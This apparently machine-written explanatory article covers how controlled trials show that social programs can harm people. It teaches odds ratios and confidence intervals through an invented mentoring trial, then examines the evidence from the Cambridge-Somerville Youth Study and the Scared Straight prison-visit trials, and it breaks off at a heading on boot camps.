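# Well-intentioned social programs that controlled evaluations found harmful

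## What does it take to show that a program harmed people?

Social programs are organised attempts to improve people's lives, such as counselling for boys at risk of turning to crime, school lessons against drug use, prison visits meant to deter young offenders, and talking sessions for survivors of accidents and disasters. Researchers have tested some of them by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part, and in several well-known cases the participants did worse. The founders meant well, and many participants were grateful.

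In medicine, harm caused by the treatment itself is called iatrogenic, and the term is now used for other kinds of help too. In *Do no harm*, Foulkes and Stringaris (2023) apply it to mental health lessons in secondary schools, parts of which seem to increase pupils' distress compared with whatever the control pupils were doing instead.

A program harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Researchers call what would have happened without the program the counterfactual. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, a review of research on meditation courses, takes a definition of this kind from psychotherapy. By this definition, a participant who improves has still been harmed if they would have improved more without the program. A participant can also get much worse for reasons unrelated to the program. *The recording of adverse events from psychological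 treatments in clinical trials* gives the example of a depressed patient who dies by suicide during treatment. The death alone does not show that the treatment caused it, and in a single case it is probably impossible to tell.

To show that a program harmed people, researchers need to compare their outcomes with what would have happened without it. They can't observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it from a control group of comparable people who do not get the program. If youth workers choose who joins, they may pick the keenest youths, or the most troubled, and the groups will differ before the program starts. Random assignment decides who joins by lot, so that only chance makes the groups differ at the outset. Welsh and Rocque (2014) point out in *When crime prevention harms* that no other way of assigning people deals with differences that nobody measured or even thought of. The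 groups can still become less comparable later, for instance if the most troubled youths drop out of one group and stay in the other.

### An invented trial

For example, researchers testing a mentoring program for young offenders might recruit 200 youths who agree to take part and randomly choose 100 of them to get a mentor. Two years later, the researchers would count how many in each group had offended again.

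| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Odds of reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program group | 41 | 59 | 41/59 = 0.69 |
| Control group | 30 | 70 | 30/70 = 0.43 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. Dividing the program group's odds by the control group's gives the odds ratio, which here is (41/59)/(30/70), or about 1.62. A ratio above 1 means the outcome is more common with the program, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common. The share who reoffended rose from 30 to 41 percent, an increase of a little over a third, not the 62 percent that readers often infer from an odds ratio of 1.62.

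The mentors may have caused the extra eleven reoffenders, or random assignment may have happened to put more difficult youths in the program group. A test of statistical significance addresses this indirectly, by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the program had no effect. Here, that would happen in about one trial in ten. By convention, researchers call a result significant only when that figure is below one in twenty, so this result is not significant. *Dealing with insufficient research evidence*, a guide for health policymakers, correctly calls the cut-off arbitrary.

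A 95 percent confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Statisticians calculate it on the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0.48 here. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves that number, is √(1/41 + 1/59 + 1/30 + 1/70), or about 0.30. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.10 and 1.07, which convert back to odds ratios of roughly 0.9 and 2.9. The 95 percent describes the method. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true odds ratio.

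So the data are consistent with a program that slightly reduces reoffending, and also with one that nearly triples the odds. Because the interval includes 1, this is a null result, meaning that researchers cannot distinguish it from no effect. That does not show that the program had no effect. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the conventional test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it.

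The mistake matters because the harm in this example would be large. If the true rates of reoffending are 41 percent with the mentors and 30 percent without, a trial with 100 youths in each group would produce a statistically significant result only a little more than one time in three. The researchers would need about 300 youths in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm.

This is why reviewers pool trials. A systematic review uses stated rules to collect all the trials of a question and, where possible, combines their results. If a second trial of the mentoring program produced exactly the same numbers, the pooled interval would run from about 1.07 to 2.45 and would no longer include 1. Five such trials would narrow it to between 1.25 and 2.11. Two trials that each found no significant effect can therefore show significant harm when combined. This calculation assumes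 that the trials tested much the same program and that the reviewers found them all. The second assumption is doubtful because journals publish favourable results more readily, as Welsh and Rocque note, and some unfavourable results are never published. When those results are missing, the review makes a program look safer than it is.

Evaluators can also mistake a harmless program for a harmful one. Welsh and Rocque rightly decline to treat a single significant negative effect as proof that a program causes harm, because a trial that measures many outcomes will turn up some bad ones by chance. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld asks for the harm to reappear in several good trials before anyone calls a therapy harmful, and *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* follows him on this point.

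### Four findings that are easy to confuse

When people say that a program failed, they may mean that it had no effect, that it did harm on average, that it harmed some participants, or that it made one outcome worse while improving another. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

To show that a program has no effect, researchers need a narrow confidence interval around an odds ratio of 1. If 30 of the 100 youths in each group had reoffended, the odds ratio would be exactly 1, but the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.83, which includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. If 30 percent of 10,000 youths in each group had reoffended, the interval would run from 0.94 to 1.06. Researchers could then say with some confidence that the program makes no difference large enough to matter, at least on average.

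A program harms people on average when the program group as a whole does worse than the control group by more than chance can easily explain. *Scoping review* (Guzman‐Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian trial of lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Six and twelve months after the lessons, symptoms such as anxiety and low mood had risen among the pupils who took them but not among the controls.

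Harm to some participants is harder to see, because an average can conceal it. In 1966 the psychologist Allen Bergin re-examined seven studies of psychotherapy in which treated and untreated people had, on average, changed by similar amounts. *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) recounts that the untreated people clustered around a modest improvement, while the treated people ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration. Therapy seemed to help some people a good deal and harm others a good deal, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The evidence was rough, because treated and untreated groups often differed in severity from the start, some of the controls found help elsewhere, and statisticians had no specific test for whether such a difference in spread was more than chance. Still, the pattern appeared in seven unrelated studies.

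Even a perfect randomized trial usually cannot show how many people a program harmed. It shows how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not what outcome each person would have had in the other group (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026). Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that a trial can instead establish the lowest and highest possible share of people harmed.

If the invented trial's percentages are treated as exact, the program must have caused at least 11 percent of the youths to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed, because reoffending is 11 points higher with the mentors. The upper limit is 41 percent, because a youth who stayed out of trouble in the program cannot have suffered this harm. If the true figure is 41 percent, the program also prevented 30 percent from reoffending, which is everyone who would have reoffended without it. The counts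 don't rule this out. If 30 percent had reoffended in both groups, the share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent, which is why Kallus objects to calling a change harmless merely because its average effect is zero.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half the youths in each group of 100 were first-time offenders, and that 21 of these 50 reoffended with a mentor, compared with 5 of 50 without. Among the youths with longer records, 20 of 50 reoffended with a mentor and 25 of 50 without. The totals are still 41 and 30, but the program must have harmed at least 16 percent of all the youths, because 16 more first-time offenders reoffended with a mentor than without, and the improvement among the other youths doesn't offset that harm. An effect on one kind of participant that differs from the average is called a subgroup effect. Guzman‐Holst and colleagues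 report a real example from a British school program, in which depressive symptoms increased among pupils who started with raised symptoms, compared with similar pupils in the control group.

Finally, a program can improve what it aims at and damage something else. If the youths with mentors attended school more often but also committed more offences, an evaluator who looked only at attendance would report a success. *Improving school climate to improve child and adolescent mental health*, a review of school programs, distinguishes "paradoxical effects", where a program worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, from "externalities", where it harms other outcomes or other people. A school course in Germany to prevent depression may have harmed another outcome. Guzman‐Holst and colleagues report that the pupils who took it became less inclined to help and share with others, while pupils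 in ordinary lessons did not change.

Many programs have no control group and only compare participants before and after. Such a comparison cannot distinguish any of these findings from the others, or from success. Suppose all the youths in the invented trial had committed an offence in the year before they joined. Two years later, the number of offenders would have fallen from 100 to 41 in the mentored group and from 100 to 30 in the control group. A before-and-after report would show only the first drop, which would make the mentoring look successful. Some improvement would have happened anyway, because teenagers grow out of crime and adults tend to refer them to programs when their behaviour is at its worst.

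The 41 participants who reoffended can't show the program's effect without a comparison to the controls. If 55 controls had reoffended, the result would have been good news, and if 41 had, it would have meant no effect on average. The separate results for first-time offenders and the rest also need to be compared with the same results among the controls, as does school attendance, which might have risen just as much without the mentors.

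### Safety as well as efficacy

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the boys of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a counselling program in Massachusetts, about thirty years later and found that the treated men were worse off than the controls on several measures. In *Cures That Harm* (2003), she argued that evaluators should routinely test social programs for safety as well as efficacy. Otherwise, she wrote, "the choice of which social programs to use will remain a dangerous guess."

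McCord complained that evaluators usually ask only whether a program works, as if the worst possible result were wasted money. The article describes five kinds of crime prevention program that seemed promising in design and execution but had harmful effects. McCord concluded that good planning guarantees neither safety nor efficacy. Participants' gratitude doesn't guarantee them either, since every one of these programs would have passed that test. She wanted evaluators to use control groups and to measure a broad range of outcomes, because a program might reduce crime while contributing to mental illness or heavy drinking. She also accused journals of rejecting reports of harm on the ground that they had no constructive value.

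McCord chose her five examples because they had gone wrong, so her article shows that well-run programs can harm people, but not how often they do. That possibility is enough reason to test social programs for harm, just as it is reasonable to test drugs for side effects without believing that most drugs are poisonous.

Two decades later, evaluators meet the demand only in part. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of trial plans in this field, which includes psychological therapies and public health programs. One plan in ten did not provide for recording harms, on the grounds that the treatment was behavioural and not expected to hurt anyone. Only 15 percent listed the harms that the researchers thought possible. Researchers who do record harms tend to borrow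 definitions from drug trials, which count medical events and class deaths and hospital admissions as serious. These definitions miss harms that are not medical. In one Welsh study, for example, pupils selected for a course in social and emotional skills thought that their teachers disliked them more for being in it.

Papaioannou and colleagues define harm more broadly, as an unintended consequence that the program plausibly caused and that concerns a participant or someone else involved. Because the causal link only has to be plausible, this definition is a rule for what to record, and researchers still have to compare the treated and control groups to establish what the program did. Researchers who monitor both groups closely can also stop a trial if the treated group begins to fare worse, as Welsh and Rocque point out. They can then use the result to warn anyone planning to copy the program.

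## Did the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study harm the boys it befriended?

McCord's warning grew out of an experiment in keeping boys out of crime. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, started planning it in 1935. Two researchers he knew, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, had studied men from a Massachusetts reformatory and found that 80 percent offended again. Cabot concluded that help had to come before boys were in trouble with the law. He paid for the test with $500,000 from a foundation named after his late wife. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), a history of the study by the team that now runs it, this was the first randomized experiment in criminology.

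Cabot's method was "directed friendship". An early account, quoted in *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010), describes the hope that an adult outside the family could offer a boy "consistent emotional support, friendship, and timely guidance". A paid counsellor, usually a trained social worker, visited each boy's home about twice a month for five and a half years on average. Counsellors took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, and urged them to go to church and join the YMCA. They also advised the parents and sent boys to doctors or psychiatrists when that seemed useful. Nearly half the boys went to summer camp. The control boys got no special services.

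Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred 1,953 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville. The selection committee looked for early signs of delinquency, such as truancy, petty theft or, in the youngest, temper tantrums. It also took about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones, so that joining would not mark a boy as bad. Psychologists then rated the boys on 142 variables, such as physical health and the father's occupation, and matched 650 of them into 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor.

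The assignment was a little less tidy than the usual account suggests. Eight boys in the program got their matches only after it had begun, and 40 boys joined a brother's group, which a coin toss had decided. Gottfredson adds that only twelve pairs had a toss of their own, which most summaries leave out. The researchers put nearly all the other pairs into about 45 sets, listed each set in two columns, and tossed once per set to decide which column got the program. They therefore made fewer than 60 tosses, not the 325 that readers assume. This matters only if the staff filled the columns in some pattern, such as listing the more promising boy first, because fewer tosses are less likely to even that out.

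Cabot died in May 1939, a few weeks before the program officially started. He had planned for ten years of friendship, but the war intervened. In 1942, with petrol rationed, the staff cut the study to 253 pairs, or 506 boys, and they closed the program at the end of 1945.

### Three follow-ups

Edwin Powers, who had directed the study, and Helen Witmer carried out the first follow-up in 1948. They checked court records for all 325 original pairs, including those the staff had dropped. Ninety-six of the boys with counsellors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the controls. The treated boys faced more charges, 264 against 216, but fewer had gone to institutions for older offenders, 8 against 15. None of these differences showed a measurable effect. The odds ratio for appearing in court, calculated as in the invented trial and ignoring the pairing, is 1.06, with an interval from 0.76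 to 1.49. Powers and Witmer thought that benefits would probably emerge as the boys matured.

*A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959) again reported no significant difference between the treated men and the controls as of 1956, when the participants were in their twenties. Among the treated men, 107 had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the controls, but the controls had more convictions in total, 344 against 315. About one man in ten had become an alcoholic, with no significant difference between the groups.

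The finding that made the study famous came from Joan McCord's third follow-up, between 1975 and 1979, when the men were in their forties and early fifties. McCord's team searched court, hospital and death records and sent out questionnaires. These are some of the results that Gottfredson gives from the first report:

| Outcome | Treated men | Control men | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more offences, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% | Official records |
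| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% | Death records |
| Had received treatment for alcoholism | 7% | 8% | Official records |
| Had received mental hospital treatment for other illnesses | 8.3% | 8.3% | Hospital records |
| White-collar or professional occupation | 29% | 43% | Questionnaires |

Equal numbers of treated and control men had a criminal conviction. The groups also gave similar answers about their satisfaction with life, use of leisure time and politics. But wherever the groups differed, the treated men did worse. Among the men who had died, the treated men had died six years earlier on average. Among those who had been in mental hospitals, the treated men had more serious diagnoses. In the questionnaires, treated men reported more alcoholism and more stress-related illness, such as high blood pressure and heart trouble. Two-thirds of the treated men nevertheless said the program had helped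 them.

The odds ratio for repeat offending, about 1.75, looks large but covers only men with a criminal record. Both groups had the same number of convicted men, so the treated group did contain more repeat offenders, but the gap across all the men was smaller than the eleven points found among those convicted. The result also fits poorly with the 1956 figures, in which the controls had more convictions in total.

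McCord's broadest comparison avoids this problem because it includes everyone. She counted the men who had at least one bad outcome: a serious crime, treatment for alcoholism, a serious mental illness or death. The share was 42 percent among the treated men and 32 percent among the controls, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifty.

### Was the comparison fair?

The most serious doubt concerns the boys dropped from the study in 1942. Welsh and colleagues attribute the cut to wartime shortages and report that the staff considered how cooperative a boy was, how much effort his counsellor had already spent on him, and how far away he lived. Gottfredson describes a more troubling rule, under which the staff "retired" boys who had relatively few needs and kept every difficult one. Most of the boys who left did so because they had adjusted well since joining.

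Whenever a treated boy left the study, his match in the control group left too. This kept the groups equal in size, which Welsh and colleagues regard as a strength, but it did not keep them comparable. The staff removed treated boys because they were doing well, but removed their matches regardless of how those boys were doing.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the program had no effect, and 130 of the 325 boys in each group, or 40 percent, were heading for trouble. The staff then drop 65 treated boys, none of whom is heading for trouble, along with their matched controls. The treated group now has 130 troubled boys among 260, or 50 percent. If the matching was worthless, 40 percent of the dropped controls were heading for trouble, which leaves 104 among 260, or 40 percent. A program with no effect would appear to have harmed one boy in ten. If the matching was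 good enough to halve the share of troubled boys among the dropped controls, the false gap shrinks to five points, and with perfect matching it disappears. The example exaggerates the gap, because some boys who were doing well in 1941 must have got into trouble later.

There are signs that the cut did bias the comparison. After most of the cases had been dropped, Powers and Witmer compared the remaining groups on 20 characteristics recorded before the program and found no significant differences. Gottfredson reexamined their figures and found that the controls had the better average on 19 of the 20. The differences were small, and many of the characteristics overlapped, so this is much weaker evidence than the same result on 20 independent characteristics would be. Still, the differences are in the direction the cut would have produced.

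*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) gives background data on the final 506 boys, and on most measures the treated boys also look more disadvantaged. They more often had an absent father (31 percent against 23) and more often lived in a poor neighbourhood (67 percent against 62). Their fathers less often had professional or white-collar jobs (10 percent against 15), which matters because the sons' own jobs are one of the outcomes. But 19 percent of the control boys' fathers were unemployed, against 8 percent of the treated boys' fathers. The gap in absent fathers may matter less than it seems, because *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design* (Welsh, 2025) reports that serious offending in this study was strongly associated with how parents brought up their sons, but not with a father's absence.

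McCord traced only the 506 boys who remained in the study. Tracing the 144 dropped boys into middle age as well would have shown how much dropping them affected the results. The only comparison it could not affect is the 1948 check of court records, which covered all the boys. That check found almost no difference between the groups, but most of the harms McCord later reported would not have been visible by then.

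The questionnaires are a separate problem, because only 113 treated men and 122 controls returned them for the first report, less than half of each group. The gap in white-collar work is based entirely on these men. Even if they were typical of their groups, the confidence interval for the fourteen-point gap would run from about 2 to 26 points. The treated men also reported more alcoholism than the controls, but the records showed no more treatment for it. They may have drunk more and avoided clinics, or years of confiding in a counsellor as children may have made it easier for them to admit to a drinking problem.

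McCord also examined many outcomes, and some would have differed significantly by chance. But chance should have favoured the treated men about as often as the controls, and every significant difference favoured the controls. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the whole pattern, even allowing for the tendency of heavy drinking, illness and early death to go together. Bias could still explain it, because if the cut left the treated group with slightly more troubled boys, that group would have done slightly worse on almost every outcome.

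A weaker criticism is that McCord's first report compared the two groups as wholes instead of comparing each man with his match, and that 26 men were missing. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) compared the matched pairs, after further searches had reduced the number of missing men to twelve. Welsh and colleagues explain that this analysis excluded both members of a pair if either was missing, which left 241 pairs, and the harmful effects remained.

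### Did the treated men die younger?

Early death was the most serious of the reported harms, but the evidence for it was among the weakest. The six-year difference in age at death was based on 24 deaths in each group. By the end of 2017, 72 years after the program ended, Welsh's team had confirmed the deaths of 446 of the 506 men, which gave them far more data to examine the question.

A follow-up found no significant difference in mortality between the treated men and the controls. Among the 235 pairs in which both men could be traced, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died. The treated men's risk of death was therefore 1.05 times the controls', with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. Deaths before the age of 40 were also similar. In 15 pairs only the treated man had died that young, and in 13 only the control had.

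The relative risk of death was close to 1, but this offers little reassurance because nearly all the men had died and the survivors were between 84 and 92 years old. Even if every treated man had died, the ratio would have reached only 1.12.

The hazard ratio is more informative because it accounts for when the men died. It compares the rates at which men still alive in each group were dying, and it was 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The best estimate is therefore that treated men died at an 18 percent higher rate, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a 41 percent higher rate. Among the men who had died, the median age at death was 69 in the treated group and 70 in the control group.

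Welsh and colleagues concluded that the effect on mortality seen in middle age had not lasted into old age, and suggested that it "may have been a singular event". In *The need for long-term follow-ups of delinquency prevention experiments*, a commentary published alongside the results, Farrington and Hawkins (2019) suggested that the earlier harmful effects may have been rather weak. That seems right for mortality. A news report from Northeastern University, where Welsh works, went further, saying that the men with counsellors had lived just as long as the others. The study doesn't show that, because its result was null and its most informative estimate leans towards harm, although the cut of 1942 alone could have produced a lean of that size.

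Death records can't show whether the program made the men more criminal. At a criminology conference in 2016, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane announced a reanalysis of the men's offending up to middle age, looking separately at the type, frequency and seriousness of their crimes. In 2022 the team was also working on a study of offending over the men's whole lives. Welsh's 2025 article uses offending records up to middle age and death records up to old age, both of which researchers had already analysed, so it adds no new data on the men's crimes. The evidence that the program increased crime still comes from the 1970s follow-up.

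### Why might friendship have done damage?

McCord initially offered four explanations. The counsellors' values may have clashed with those of the boys' families and left the boys with a conflict that later made them ill. The boys may have come to depend on help and resented losing it. They may have grown up expecting more from life than they got. Or years of attention from a welfare agency may have led them to see themselves as needing help.

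When McCord tested these ideas against the questionnaires, she found support only for the one about disappointed expectations. Treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages than untreated men. This evidence is thin, since the two groups did not differ in how satisfied they said they were with life in general, and nobody had measured the men's expectations when they were boys.

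After reading the counsellors' case files, Witmer suspected that the boys who benefited already had other people and resources to rely on, while many of the most disturbed boys got worse. When McCord checked, she found no sign that the results depended on how likely a boy had seemed at the start to become delinquent.

Two decades later McCord examined the summer camps. The psychologist Thomas Dishion had found that teenage boys reward one another with laughter and approval for talking about breaking rules, and that those who do so tend to behave worse later. Directed friendship mostly paired one boy with one adult, but at camp the boys had plenty of time together with little supervision. In 1999 McCord, Dishion and François Poulin compared the boys who had gone to camp with their matched controls.

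Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matches. For boys who went more than once, when only one member of a matched pair turned out badly, the odds were about ten to one that it was the camper. In a news release that ScienceBlog carried, Dishion said that none of the boys appeared to have benefited from the program and that the repeat campers had done worst.

But the counsellors chose which boys went to camp, rather than assigning them at random, and they chose after getting to know the boys. A counsellor who saw a boy getting into trouble in 1940 might well have sent him to camp for a second summer. The researchers had already chosen that boy's match, who had not been singled out for getting into trouble. Comparing the two would make the camp look harmful even if it had no effect.

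Gottfredson raises this objection and notes that the researchers did not report how many of the boys who went to camp more than once, the group that matters here, had an early prediction of delinquency. They reported that 41 percent of the boys who ever went to camp had such a prediction, against 33 percent of those who never went, a difference that was not significant. No one had recorded what the boys talked about at camp, either. McCord and other colleagues later acknowledged that the choice of campers might have biased the result.

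Dishion also described a pattern in which the boys who received the most attention for the longest time fared worst. The same objection applies, because counsellors had good reason to give the most attention to the boys with the most problems.

The counsellors' choice of troubled boys for camp could explain why bad outcomes were concentrated among the boys who went, but not why the treated group as a whole did worse than the controls. If McCord's overall finding is sound, something in the program harmed the boys, and the camps are a plausible cause. But if the cut of 1942 created the overall difference, the program may have done no harm. Welsh's 2025 article treats the camp analysis as support for a causal effect of deviant peers, which overstates what this kind of comparison can show.

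### How strong is the case for harm?

There is good evidence that directed friendship failed to prevent crime. Neither the early follow-ups nor the later one found the benefit Cabot had hoped for, and the first follow-up covered every boy the researchers had assigned. The follow-ups could have missed a small reduction in offending, but not a large one. Some defenders of the program have argued that the counsellors never fully put Cabot's idea into practice. That may be true, but the boys still received years of friendly attention, which is more than most programs of this kind can offer.

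The program probably caused harm on some outcomes, particularly repeat offending and stress-related illness, but the evidence is not conclusive. The cut alone could explain the whole ten-point gap in bad outcomes only if matching on 142 variables had achieved almost nothing, and the small differences in the boys' backgrounds suggest that the matching worked better than that. A moderate bias combined with chance could still explain the gap. The evidence that the program shortened lives is weaker. Summer camps could plausibly have caused the harm, but this study could not test that properly.

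## Do prison visits and boot camps reduce youth offending?

The evidence against Cabot's program comes from a single experiment. The evidence on prison visits meant to scare teenagers out of crime is firmer, because several teams of researchers tested them separately in eight American states. The best-known prison program took only two or three hours, whereas Cabot's counsellors befriended each boy for years.

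Scared Straight began in the 1970s at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. According to Prison Legal News' *50 Years After Starting "Scared Straight"*, a prisoner, Rick Rowe, had the idea and the warden, Bob Hatrak, founded the program. James Finckenauer, a Rutgers University criminologist, later evaluated it in stages. The first report, *Juvenile Awareness Project HELP Evaluation Report No. 1* by Finckenauer and Storti, describes the Lifers' Group, about 40 men serving sentences of more than 25 years, who began receiving young visitors in September 1976. The men showed them an isolation cell and an ordinary cell block, then took them to the auditorium for an aggressive talk about prison life. They sorted the visitors into "the good", "the bad" and "the ugly" by how much trouble they had been in, and adjusted their language for each group. They hoped that teenagers who ignored their parents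 might listen to men who were in prison for their own crimes.

The visits were based on deterrence, the idea that people avoid crime when they expect punishment to be certain, swift or severe. Finckenauer's *Juvenile Awareness Project Evaluation Report No. 2* (1979) explains why the visits could only emphasize severity. The prisoners couldn't make arrest more likely or the courts faster, and teenagers who had been to court knew they would probably be punished lightly. Earlier surveys of young people had found that expecting severe punishment did little to deter them, so Finckenauer expected the visits to make no difference.

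### The film and its success rate

On 2 November 1978 a Los Angeles television station showed *Scared Straight*, a documentary about a session at Rahway prison. Lundman (1996) recounts the film's claims in a book chapter also titled *Scared Straight*. The film presented 17 teenagers as frequent and serious offenders, and reported that 16 of them were law-abiding three months later. It also claimed that about 90 percent of the nearly 8,000 young people who had visited the prison by then had stayed out of further trouble. The film later reached a national audience, and more than 30 places across the country copied the program.

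The film had no control group, so its 90 percent success rate doesn't show how many visitors would have avoided offending anyway. Many of them had never offended before the visit. Finckenauer checked the court records of 46 visitors and found no earlier offence for 19 of them. He also followed 35 similar youths who did not go to Rahway. After at least six months, 89 percent of them had no new offence on record, almost the same as the film's figure for visitors.

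Earlier claims had the same fault. Finckenauer and Storti quote one from August 1978 that the visits had cut reoffending from 86.2 percent to 10.2 percent. Some of the figures in circulation came from letters that the Lifers sent to parents and guardians, who did not have to reply and did not always know what their children were doing.

### Finckenauer's trial

Finckenauer planned to randomly assign 100 youths, half to visit Rahway prison and half to a control group. He approached 21 of the agencies that sent young people to the prison, such as probation departments and counselling services. Only nine took part, and some did not follow the random assignment. He ended up with 46 visitors and 35 controls. At follow-up, 19 of the visitors (41 percent) had a new offence on record, compared with four of the controls (11 percent). The odds ratio is 5.45, with a confidence interval from 1.65 to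 18.02.

Fifty-nine percent of the visitors had offended before the study, compared with 40 percent of the controls. Finckenauer dismissed this difference because it was not statistically significant, but a sample of 81 youths is too small for that to show the two groups were alike.

A better check is to use his figures to compare youths with and without an earlier record separately. Among those without a record, 6 of 19 visitors offended, compared with 1 of 21 controls. Among those with a record, 13 of 27 visitors offended again, compared with 3 of 14 controls. If the same share of controls as visitors had had a record, about 14.5 percent of the controls would have offended instead of 11 percent. The difference in earlier records therefore explains only about three points of the 30-point gap.

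Differences between the groups that court records don't capture are a bigger concern, because an agency that ignored the random assignment may have sent the youths it was most worried about on the visits. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) gives separate results for the agencies that followed the rules. In those agencies, 31 percent of the youths who visited and 17 percent of the controls offended again. That 14-point gap is less than half the original one, and with so few youths it could easily be due to chance. It's also unclear how many agencies broke the rules, since the review says three of eleven in one place and six of eleven in another. Finckenauer's trial is therefore good evidence against the film's claims but poor evidence of how much harm the visits did.

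### Nine trials together

Petrosino and colleagues wrote their review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013) is their version for Cochrane, the equivalent organisation in medicine. Both reviews use the same trials, so neither independently confirms the other.

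The authors found nine trials, published between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants. Nearly all were boys, and the average age in each trial was between 15 and 17. Every trial compared a prison visit with no program at all. Seven of them reported what share of each group offended again:

| Program | Visitors who reoffended | Controls who reoffended | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
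| Reformatory tours, Michigan | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Menard prison, Illinois | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| JOLT, Michigan | not stated | not stated | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Insiders, Virginia | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Face-to-Face, Texas | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
| Rahway, New Jersey | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
| SQUIRES, California | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

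The seven trials together give an odds ratio of 1.68, with an interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30 percent of youths would have reoffended anyway, about 42 percent would do so after a visit, with a range of 34 to 50 percent. This calculation assumes that all the visits had the same true effect. Allowing the effect to vary between programs, which is more realistic, gives an odds ratio of 1.72 and a slightly wider interval, from 1.13 to 2.62.

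Petrosino and colleagues then repeated the analysis without the trials they trusted least, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio stayed above 1 each time. Without Finckenauer's trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). Without the JOLT trial, whose researchers had dropped an unknown number of youths who failed to turn up, it rises to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08). Without either trial, it is 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58).

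All seven odds ratios are above 1, which also suggests harm. If the visits made no difference, each trial's ratio would have been about as likely to fall above 1 as below it, and all seven would have fallen above 1 about once in 128 times. The two trials missing from the table don't contradict this pattern. In Mississippi, visitors averaged 1.32 offences in the following year and controls averaged 1.25. In Kansas, the researchers reported no difference in official records but an increase in the offences that visitors admitted to, although they had lost 40 percent of an already small group.

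Unpublished failures are less of a concern here than in many reviews. Petrosino and colleagues searched for unpublished work, and five of their nine trials came from government documents or dissertations. Several agencies that evaluated their own programs reported bad results.

### How far to trust the result

The trials are small, and only two of the seven show clear harm on their own: Finckenauer's, whose random assignment broke down, and a 1967 trial of 60 boys in Michigan, whose brief report barely describes the program. The reviewers never excluded both at once. Doing so with their figures gives an odds ratio of about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96, which includes no effect. This isn't a fair best estimate, because removing the two worst results is bound to make the visits look safer. But it shows how much the finding of harm depends on two trials with fewer than 150 youths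 between them.

Another limitation is that official records count only the offences that come to light. In Texas, boys who had spent 13 hours living as inmates had worse court records than the controls but admitted to fewer offences, although neither difference was significant. Most of the follow-ups were also short. In Virginia, the visitors did slightly better than the controls after nine and twelve months, but the researchers had lost 42 percent of the participants by nine months and 55 percent by twelve.

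Evaluators of a similar program in Oklahoma remarked that if two hours in a prison cannot turn a teenager away from crime, it's odd to think that two hours could push one into it. This is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates of harm, but a weaker reason to doubt any harm at all, since the visits brought troubled teenagers together and they could have kept influencing each other afterward. None of the trials tested this kind of explanation. The obvious alternative, that brutal language provokes defiance, fits badly with the 1967 trial, in which the boys apparently only toured a reformatory and still did much worse than the controls.

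Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, objected that the trials were too old to apply to modern programs. Petrosino and colleagues replied that the results had not improved between 1967 and 1983. That doesn't really answer him, because programs could have changed a great deal since then. But searches up to December 2011 found no new eligible trials, so nobody had shown that the newer versions were safe either. The reviewers reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to run such a program. Prisons have continued to run them, and Hatrak said in 2024 that he would do it again.

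The nine trials show that prison visits are not a useful way to prevent crime, since none found a convincing benefit. The visits probably increase offending, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The trials also show why the visits could look successful to anyone without a control group. In Illinois, all the participants, parents and teachers who answered the researchers' surveys supported the program. In California, the visitors scored better than the controls on all eight measures of attitude, such as attitudes to crime and the police, but more of them were arrested. At Rahway, Finckenauer and Storti found a significant difference on only one of nine attitude measures. The visitors had come to think worse of crime, as the sponsors wanted. Petrosino and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a harmful change.

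### Boot camps

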